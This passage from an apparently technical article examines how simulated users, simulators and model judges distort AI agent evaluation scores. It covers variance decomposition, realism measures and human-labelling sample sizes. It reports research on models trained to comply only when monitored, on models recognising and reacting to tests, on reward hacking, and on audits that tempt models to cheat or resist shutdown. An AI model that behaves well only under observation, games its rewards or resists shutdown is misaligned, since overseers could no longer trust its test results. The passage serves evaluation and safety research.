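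If the new episodes come from the simulation, the simulator is trained on its own errors. Suppose it sometimes reports a late refund as valid, and training makes the agent request late refunds more often. The next version of the simulator then trains on many examples in which a 45-day-old order qualifies for a refund. In the earlier false-pass calculation, an agent with 60 true successes in 100 episodes scored 63.6 with a judge that shared the simulator's errors. If retraining raises the simulator's error rate from 10 to 40 percent, the score rises almost 11 points to 74.4, although the agent hasn't changed.

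Retraining a simulator can make the score misleading even if the simulator becomes more accurate. If the new version simulates customers who are more confused, as real customers are, the score may fall even as the agent improves. A simulated customer trained on successful conversations could instead raise the score without any improvement in the agent, by giving the delivery date sooner.

There is little direct evidence of how large this drift would be, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured something related at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next response. For GPT-5.4, they compared results from users' conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, with results from users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The estimated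 rate of each type of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Episodes from an older agent can therefore remain useful for a new one, at least when real people wrote the messages and the test covers a single response.

Training the simulator against a judge is harder than training it on recorded data. An appendix to *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy wrote user messages, the other guessed whether each message was real or synthetic, and the researchers updated them in turn. The training was unstable and never converged. The researchers gave up quickly and think the method might work with more effort, so this is weak evidence against it. Such training can also teach the simulator the wrong behavior. The Qwen Team's simulator learned to add praise to its observations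 because its judge rewarded praise.

A test can change with the agent even if the simulator doesn't. In the regulatory settings, Liu and colleagues turned every successful loophole into a new rule for later plans to follow, and continued for 100 rounds in five settings. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes, often by rewording the same trick to comply with the new rules. A score from round 100 isn't comparable with one from round 10, because the later plan had to satisfy many more rules. A developer who closes each exploit as it appears in the refund test would have the same problem, and would need to keep an unchanged copy of the test to measure progress.

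### Good behaviour only when someone is watching

The errors described so far make a wrong action look right. Training can also produce an agent that acts correctly in the test but behaves differently after release. In this case, the simulator and the judge might make no mistakes.

The growth calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the support agent pays the forbidden refund in 90 percent of monitored episodes. In 9 percent it declines only because it is being monitored, and in 1 percent it would decline either way. Declining earns a reward of 1 and paying earns 0. After ten updates, the agent declines in almost every monitored episode. But both kinds of declining earned the same reward, so their ratio is still nine to one, and the agent declines in only about 10 percent of unmonitored episodes. The gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour has grown from 9 to 90 percentage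 points, even though the reward never favoured declining only when monitored.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in a real model. They first trained Kimi K2.6 to have a strong goal of helping as many people as possible, to treat rules as a means to that goal and to understand how monitoring works. They didn't give it examples of behaving differently when monitored. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where a company policy conflicts with the user's interests. In one task, the policy requires a sales agent to recommend the paid plan to everyone, although the free plan suits the user. A file in the environment shows whether someone is monitoring the session, and the policy document includes a warning that a violation could end the agent's deployment.

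All the training episodes were monitored, and the reward depended only on task quality and compliance with the policy. Before training, the model complied 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. After training, the gap was 43 to 95 points. The model also cited monitoring as a reason to comply much more often in its written reasoning.

The effect depended on what the model was like before training. After the same reinforcement learning, the behaviour of a control model without the implanted goals didn't depend on monitoring in two of the three tasks, and did only to some extent in the third. The full procedure worked on one other model, worked partly on a second and failed on the Nemotron models. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had also worded the tasks so that the model's early compliance would mostly come from reasoning about monitoring. The result shows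 that ordinary rewards can amplify such a tendency, but not how common the tendency is.

The model showed almost no evaluation awareness, so it was reacting to the monitoring file, an explicit cue, rather than to a suspicion that the environment was artificial. An agent trained on simulated responses might learn to use their style or errors as a similar cue. This is an inference from the experiment, and it assumes the agent can tell simulated responses from real ones.

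### Whether an agent can recognise a simulation

Models seem to have some information about whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activations of each of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in deployment still gave a probability of 15 to 55 percent that they were being evaluated.

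Petri is especially easy to recognise as a test, because its auditor invents the user, the tools and their results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite unrealistic moves. Together with more detailed scenarios, it reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3 percent. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2 percent and the scenarios alone by 21.7 percent. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall as well but says it has no concrete evidence of how much.

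A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a different measure. A judge sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is how often it picks the audit transcript. A rate of 50 percent would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart.

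Giving Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent in five scenarios that tempt the target to cheat on a software test. The judge flagged the environment as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of.

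Other changes helped less.

| Type of audit | Change | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on software tests | None | 4.6% |
| Cheating on software tests | Real deployment material | 32.8% |
| Resisting shutdown | Real deployment material | Near 0% |
| Resisting shutdown | More detailed scenario | 15.0% |
| Resisting shutdown | Both | 19.3% |
| Flattering users, first message only | None | 23% |
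| Flattering users, first message only | Tool that writes realistic messages | 47% |

The rates for different types of audit aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different sets of real transcripts. In the shutdown audits, the target learns that a newer model is about to replace it and has a chance to prevent this. That situation looks like a test no matter how realistic the files are.

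The last two rows come from *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, which gave the auditor a model that imitates how real people write. The auditor's first messages became almost indistinguishable from real ones, but complete audits were no more realistic. The share of cases in which the judge mentioned unrealistic user behaviour fell from 21 to 7 percent, but the judge still detected the conversations' tidy storylines and harmful subjects. Giving the auditor a file of real user messages as inspiration also made little difference.

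Whenever the target said it suspected a test, Kissane and colleagues went back, rewrote the auditor's message and sampled a new response. This reduced stated suspicion in the final version of each audit, but they abandoned the approach. The reduction is weak evidence of realism, because resampling can select responses in which the target suspects a test but happens not to say so.

The realism win rate has limits too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge in the main experiment. The judge had two transcripts to compare and the information that one was a test, whereas a target has only its own conversation. The judge also tended to misclassify real conversations about harmful subjects as tests. The win rate therefore doesn't prove whether the target recognised the audit.

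### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The concern behind this work is that an agent will behave better in a test than after release. Realism and stated suspicion don't directly measure that difference in behaviour. In the software audits, the large increase in realism had no significant effect on how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, but there were only 50 audits per condition, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, though the margins of error were wide. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is in deployment.

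A change in behaviour can have other causes. Most misbehaviour stayed at similar levels after Petri 2.0's improvements, but several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that the more realistic scenarios had made the opportunities for such actions less obvious, and some models had missed them. A developer who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models behaved better because they no longer suspected a test.

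Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested without changing the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two from 2025. Abdelnabi and Salem altered internal activations related to test awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed, although the size and direction of the change differed between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being in a test, which changed how often models acted covertly. Recognising a test can therefore affect behaviour, but not always in the direction developers fear. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might also behave worse in a simulation because it expects no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that, in open models, the ability to detect a test and a change in behaviour don't always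 occur together.

The most direct check is to compare behaviour in a simulation with behaviour after release, as Williams and colleagues did. They estimated how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave by having them continue real conversations, and later measured the rates in real use. Across 60 comparisons, the estimated and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The models also showed about as much evaluation awareness in these simulations as in real use, and far less than in traditional tests. The same model graded the simulated and real responses, so a constant bias in the judge would mostly cancel out.

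This method predicted the direction of change correctly in 84 percent of cases where the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute this error, their largest, and most of the other large ones to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that didn't behave as they do in ChatGPT. A simulation can therefore miss most of a model's misbehaviour even if the model never suspects it is being tested.

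## Tests that locate an error in the agent, the simulator or the judge

When a score is wrong, the developer has to find out whether to repair the agent, the simulator or the judge. Changing them one at a time shows how much each affects the score. Running cases whose correct result is known shows whether a part makes a particular kind of mistake.

### Dividing the variance of the scores

In a crossed experiment, every agent is run with every simulator, and every judge scores every transcript. An invented version of the refund test has two agents and two language models. Each model serves as both a simulated customer and a judge. Customer 1 gives a fact only when the agent asks for it, while customer 2 volunteers it. The table shows the percentage of episodes that each judge passes.

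| | Customer 1, judge 1 | Customer 1, judge 2 | Customer 2, judge 1 | Customer 2, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 66 | 68 | 64 | 74 |
| Agent B | 48 | 54 | 66 | 80 |

The eight scores have a mean of 65 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 91. Agent A averages 68 and agent B averages 62. Each is 3 points from the mean, so the difference between the agents contributes 3² = 9 to the variance. The same calculation gives the contributions of the customers and the judges.

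An *interaction* is an effect that depends on a particular pairing. A leads by 16 points with customer 1 and trails by 4 with customer 2, so its average lead is 6. The lead with each customer differs from that average by 10 points, or 5 points for each agent, which contributes 5² = 25.

| Source | Effect on the scores | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A averages 6 points more than B | 9 | 10% |
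| Simulator | Customer 2 adds 12 points on average | 36 | 40% |
| Judge | Judge 2 adds 8 points on average | 16 | 18% |
| Agent and simulator | A leads by 16 or trails by 4 | 25 | 27% |
| Agent and judge | A leads by 8 or by 4 | 1 | 1% |
| Simulator and judge | Scores are 4 points higher when both are the same model | 4 | 4% |

The simulator accounts for the largest share, but a shift that raises both agents' scores equally leaves A's lead unchanged. The interaction between agent and simulator, however, can reverse the ranking, because a developer who used only customer 1 would release A and one who used only customer 2 would release B. The experiment can't show which customer is more realistic.

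The test in the last row would show whether a judge overlooks mistakes made by the simulator when both use the same model. It requires running all four pairings of simulator and judge, including the one missing from the PayPal runs.

A uniform shift cancels only if both agents face the same conditions. If the developer tested A last year with customer 1 and B this year with customer 2, the measured difference between A and B would include the 12 points. A shift can also look like an interaction when scores are close to 100 percent. If an easier customer multiplies every agent's odds of success by 2.7, an agent at 50 percent rises to 73 and one at 90 percent rises to 96. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 23, but the order stays the same.

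### Why more tasks may not help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, avoid this ceiling problem by dividing the variance on a logarithmic scale of odds. They studied scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions, but the same mathematics applies to simulators. With simulators in place of scaffolds, their formula for the reliability of a ranking is

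$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{AT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{AS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between agents, $\sigma_{AT}^2$ and $\sigma_{AS}^2$ are the variances from the agents' interactions with tasks and simulators, $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance, and $n_T$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of tasks and simulators in the experiment. A reliability of 1 means the measured differences between agents would persist with other tasks and simulators of the same kind.

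Adding tasks shrinks every term in the denominator that contains $n_T$, but doesn't affect $\sigma_{AS}^2/n_S$. If the variance is 9 between agents and 25 for the interaction between agents and simulators, one simulator gives a reliability of at most 9/34, or 0.26, even with infinitely many tasks. Five simulators raise the limit to 9/14, or 0.64.

Across 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models independently of their scaffolds. Adding infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore have plenty of tasks and still rank models unreliably, though these figures don't measure how large the interaction with simulators usually is.

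### Swapping a judge and swapping a simulator

A developer can have a second judge score the stored transcripts, as with Petri, but has to run a new episode after swapping the simulator, because the swap changes what the agent does next. For example, if customer 2 gives the delivery date in her first message, the agent's old replies no longer fit the conversation.

Three agents, three simulators and 100 scenarios with two runs each make 1,800 episodes. A fourth judge would add 1,800 verdicts but no episodes, while a fourth simulator would require 600 new episodes. Each scenario needs repeated runs because the agent may behave differently the second time, and a single run would mix that variation with the simulator's effect. Some judges need more than a transcript. A rule that compares databases needs a saved copy of the final database, and a judge that takes part in the scene can't score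 an old episode in the same way.

When judging is expensive, *CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes rotating the judges across episodes. If each judge scores equally often, their fixed tendencies to be strict or lenient affect the average score exactly as much as they would if the full panel scored every episode. Rotation doesn't correct for a judge's preference for a particular agent. Asking one judge twice is usually a poor substitute for adding a second judge. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of the same judge.

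*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) is the closest real example of the full design. It tested 25 agent configurations on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks and had four models judge the transcripts. The reference was the benchmark's own reward, which is mostly computed by code. The experiment was then repeated with another company's model as the customer. The main judge's ranking of the agents correlated with the reward at 0.94 with the first customer and 0.93 with the second.

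They conclude that the ranking reflects the quality of the agents. But a customer who made the task easier for some agents would raise those agents' rewards and the judge's scores for them, so both correlations could stay high while the ranking changed. A more direct test of the interaction would compare the agents' rewards between the two customers.

In the same data, adding judges didn't help to rank agents with similar rewards. When two agents' rewards differed by less than 10 percentage points, the main judge preferred the agent with the lower reward in 27 of 87 pairs (31 percent), compared with 0.9 percent of pairs when the difference was larger. Averaging all four judges gave the same error rate for the close pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Each agent's reward also had a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so the reward itself can't reliably order many of these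 pairs.

Bodhwani and colleagues also measured an interaction between agent and judge. They subtracted GPT-5.5's scores from Claude Opus 4.8's, and the difference was 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. They attribute this to self-preference by the Claude judge, but the calculation would give the same result if GPT-5.5 were unusually strict with Claude agents.

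### SimpleAudit's three requirements

Simula's *SimpleAudit* is an open-source tool for comparing the safety of models when no labelled test exists for the relevant language or sector. Like Petri, it uses an auditor, a target and a judge. The underlying study, *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), sets three requirements for such a tool. It must distinguish between targets known to differ in safety, its scores must depend more on the target than on the auditor or the judge, and those scores must be stable across repeated audits.

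The targets were Qwen3.5 models in three sizes. Each size had a normal version and an "abliterated" one, modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The researchers used eight Norwegian scenarios, ran each combination ten times and had judges of different sizes score the same transcripts. They required the auditor and the judge to be at least as large as the target, so they left out some combinations of sizes.

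SimpleAudit met the first requirement. With the two larger local models as auditor and judge, a normal model scored higher than its abliterated copy with a probability between 0.89 and 1.00.

For the second requirement, the researchers calculated a *partial η²* for each part:

$$\eta^2_{p} = \frac{SS_{\text{part}}}{SS_{\text{part}} + SS_{\text{unexplained}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared differences. The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of the total variance. In the invented example above, the agents' partial η² would be 9/(9 + 30) = 0.23, although they account for only 10 percent of the variance. If SimpleAudit's design were balanced, the shares would be roughly 38 percent for the target, 14 for the auditor, 12 for the judge and 36 unexplained.

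The unexplained part includes the interactions, which the researchers did not estimate separately. The same conversion leaves only about 8 percent unexplained among the normal models and 18 percent among the abliterated ones. Combining the two groups would not make individual runs more random, so the larger unexplained share in the combined data more likely arises because the choice of auditor or judge affects the two kinds of model differently.

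A strong auditor can hide the differences between targets. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the normal models' scores barely differed. Similarly, a simulated customer who could pressure every support agent into paying the refund would not help in choosing between agents. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend an auditor that matches the capability of the targets. They expect much of the judge's influence to cancel out when targets are compared, because judges disagreed mostly about how severe a failure was, but they did not measure how much cancels out.

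The evidence for stability is weaker than it looks. For normal models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and the score from nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But the ten-run average included those nine runs, so the two had to be close. If the runs were independent, this overlap alone would make the nine-run distance one-ninth of the one-run distance, which is almost exactly the reduction observed. Two new sets of ten runs would typically differ by about 4 points on a single scenario, and by less on an average over all eight.

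The researchers then applied the requirements to Petri and asked whether at least one of its 38 default dimensions would pass. "Concerning" passed. It separated normal and abliterated models almost perfectly, and the target had the largest partial η² (0.20), though this was well below SimpleAudit's. Scores for "admirable" depended at least as much on the judge (0.26) as on the target (0.20). "Unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mostly on the target but didn't reliably separate normal from abliterated models, so a score can reflect real differences between agents and still measure something other than safety.

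In SimpleAudit's own setup, Simula uses the judge's model as the auditor too by default. An analysis without interaction terms can't detect whether a judge is more lenient with conversations that its own model conducted.

### Planting defects in the simulated user

The abliterated models are agents with a known defect. Zhou and colleagues, who told a simulated user to favour one agent, also planted nine other defects in simulated users to test whether existing metrics would detect them. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents on web apps, games and other projects. For each session, a language model replayed the user twice, once with normal instructions and once with a defect. The defects included pursuing a different goal, ignoring requirements, stopping early, approving broken work and revealing every requirement at the start.

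The researchers tested suites of metrics adapted from three earlier projects. A suite detected a defect if at least one of its metrics scored the defective replays reliably lower than normal ones. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten defects, and VISTA detected five. One defect VISTA missed was users approving broken work. When every user in a group did this, VISTA's best metric scored the normal group higher only about 1 percent of the time.

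Their own suite has three levels:

- *Ranking agreement* compares the simulated users' ranking of agents with a reference ranking.
- *Population fidelity* compares groups of simulated and real users, for example on how often they report bugs and how they react to errors.
- *Trace fidelity* checks whether each replay preserves the original user's goal, requirements and persona.

This suite detected all ten defects. The comparison favours it, because the researchers designed it after seeing what the others missed, and its larger number of metrics gave it more chances to detect something. A detected defect is also a difference on average, which may not appear in a single pair. For users who stopped early, the best trace metric scored the normal replay higher in only 56 percent of pairs, where chance is 50 percent. The population metrics missed this defect entirely. The normal simulated users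 talked for longer than real people, so ending their sessions early made them look more realistic.

In a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions, none was best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator produced the ranking of nine agents that agreed most with the reference ranking. Its correlation corresponds to 6 of the 36 pairs of agents being in the wrong order. The simulator with the highest population fidelity had about 10 pairs in the wrong order. A developer might therefore choose one simulator to compare agents and a different one to produce realistic conversations.

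The reference ranking came from real users' reactions, which a language model classified as positive or negative. It therefore measures how satisfied users were, not whether the agent completed the task.

### Cases with a known correct result

A few control cases can locate errors without a full crossed experiment. The table assumes that the refund test requires the agent to decline and explain why.

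| Control case | Correct verdict | Likely source of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | Fail | Scoring rule or judge |
| Scripted agent that declines correctly | Pass | Simulator, scenario or judge |
| Task that no agent can pass | Fail | Simulator if it invents a solution, otherwise judge |
| Late refund with a planted false delivery date | Fail | Judge, or the evidence it receives |
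| Late refund, judged with and without the true facts | Fail both times | Missing evidence if only the first judge is right |

An agent that does nothing and a scripted agent that completes the task are most useful together, because a judge that fails everything would still score the inactive agent correctly. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair failing software, runs both on each of its 17 tasks in every experiment. The scripted repair scored 1 and the inactive agent scored 0 on every task. The inactive agent that Zhu and colleagues tested on τ-bench would have failed this check because it passed some tasks. Neither control covers an agent that does part of the job or makes a plausible mistake.

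If no agent can pass a task, any pass is an error, so nobody has to label the transcripts to find false passes. For example, the developer could delete the kettle order from the scenario and ask the agent when the kettle will be delivered. If the simulated order system invents a date, the simulator is at fault. If the system correctly reports that no such order exists but the judge passes an agent that made up a date, the judge is at fault.

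Bodhwani and colleagues stopped an agent after six steps, too few to complete its tasks. The coded reward was 0 in every episode. A model judge that could see the tool calls and the goal gave this agent 2.70 out of 7, compared with 4.07 to 4.50 for versions that worked. A model that judged only how the conversation felt gave it 4.87, as high as the highest score it gave any working version.

That comparison also suggests how much the judge's evidence matters. Across all 25 agents, 20 percent of the conversations that the better-informed judge approved had failed, compared with 33 percent for the other judge and 40 percent of conversations overall. However, the two judges also had different instructions. A cleaner test would keep the model, instructions and transcripts the same and add only the true facts, so that any difference in missed failures would be due to the missing evidence.

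The developer can test whether a judge catches simulator errors by inserting them into stored transcripts. For example, in a transcript where the agent refunds the kettle, the developer can change the delivery date in the tool's response from 45 days ago to 12. A judge that also has the true date should fail the episode. The share of such episodes it passes estimates $m$, the rate at which it misses the simulator's mistakes.

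Some published benchmarks contain false tool results. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares tools' descriptions with what their code does. In MedAgentBench, a test with simulated health records, a tool returns a message that the agent's changes have been made, although the code never changes a record. The benchmark's judge relies on that message, so it measures whether the agent sent the right request. The benchmark's creators had documented this simplification, but the agent receives no sign of it.

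Researchers also found errors in τ²-bench's code. One tool should add mobile data only to active phone lines, but it also adds data to suspended ones. In episodes the researchers constructed to trigger this error, the scoring rule passed the faulty tool and failed a repaired one. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the error, so the finding doesn't mean published scores are wrong.

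Bellibatlu and colleagues also planted defects to test their checker, which missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, the checker had a suitable rule but never made a tool call that would have exposed the defect. If such a checker finds no defects, that is therefore only weak evidence that the tools work.

A judge can also be given information it shouldn't have. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), the judge's input included labels from the mechanism that controls what the simulated user reveals. With this judge, one effect was estimated at 0.187, with a confidence interval well above zero. When separate calls without shared context judged the two sides of the conversation, the estimate was 0.150 and the interval included zero. The estimate changed little, so the comparison doesn't show that the labels caused the effect, but the evidence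 for the effect became much weaker.

### What people should check, and how often

A crossed experiment helps a developer decide whether to replace the simulated customer or the judge with people first. In the invented example, changing the customer moves A's lead by 20 points and changing the judge moves it by 4, so the developer should pay for human customers. Without such an experiment, the judge is the easier place to start, because people can label stored transcripts.

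The labellers need the true facts, since an invented delivery date would mislead them too. They also need to assess the outcome, not how pleasant the conversation was. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, three people rated 150 conversations without knowing the results. Of the 40 conversations they found satisfying, 57.5 percent had failed, almost the same as the 57.3 percent of the whole sample.

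To limit the number of false passes in a score, the developer can draw random episodes from those that the judge passed and have people label them. If a share $p$ of all passes are false, the chance of finding none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$ to be ruled out with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

If labellers check 59 passes and find no errors, that is enough to conclude that at most 5 percent of passes are false. With a reported score of 70 percent, the agent would then have truly succeeded in at least 66.5 percent of all episodes. If the labellers find one false pass, the same conclusion requires 93 labelled passes. Lowering the limit to 1 percent requires 299 labelled passes without an error.

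Each agent needs its own sample. In the earlier false-pass calculation, where the judge shared the simulator's errors, samples of 59 would contain about 13 false passes for agent B and 3 for agent A, enough to make the developer doubt that B is better.

Correcting a score with the Rogan–Gladen formula takes more labels, because it requires the share of *failures* that the judge passes. If an agent fails 40 percent of its episodes, the developer has to label about 148 random episodes to find 59 failures.

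These limits apply only to the agent that produced the sample. In the earlier growth calculation, about one pass in 60 is false before training, so a sample of 59 passes has a 37 percent chance of containing none. After 15 updates, 87 percent of passes are false with the same judge. Agreement can also fall without any training, as it did when Wahi tested a judge on more code directories.

Corrections may not carry over to new cases. Bodhwani and colleagues used human ratings to adjust for the judge's bias with different types of simulated customer. This raised the correlation with the coded reward from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for the adjustment, but the correlation fell to 0.68 for customer types they had left out. They recommend repeating the comparison with a reliable reward whenever the judge, the simulator or the group of agents changes.

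For a newly trained agent, the developer needs a new sample of passes. The developer should also label extra episodes from scenarios that the old agent failed and the new one passes, because both real improvements and newly learned exploits will appear there. The developer should analyse these extra labels separately, since the calculation for 59 episodes is valid only for a random sample of all passes.
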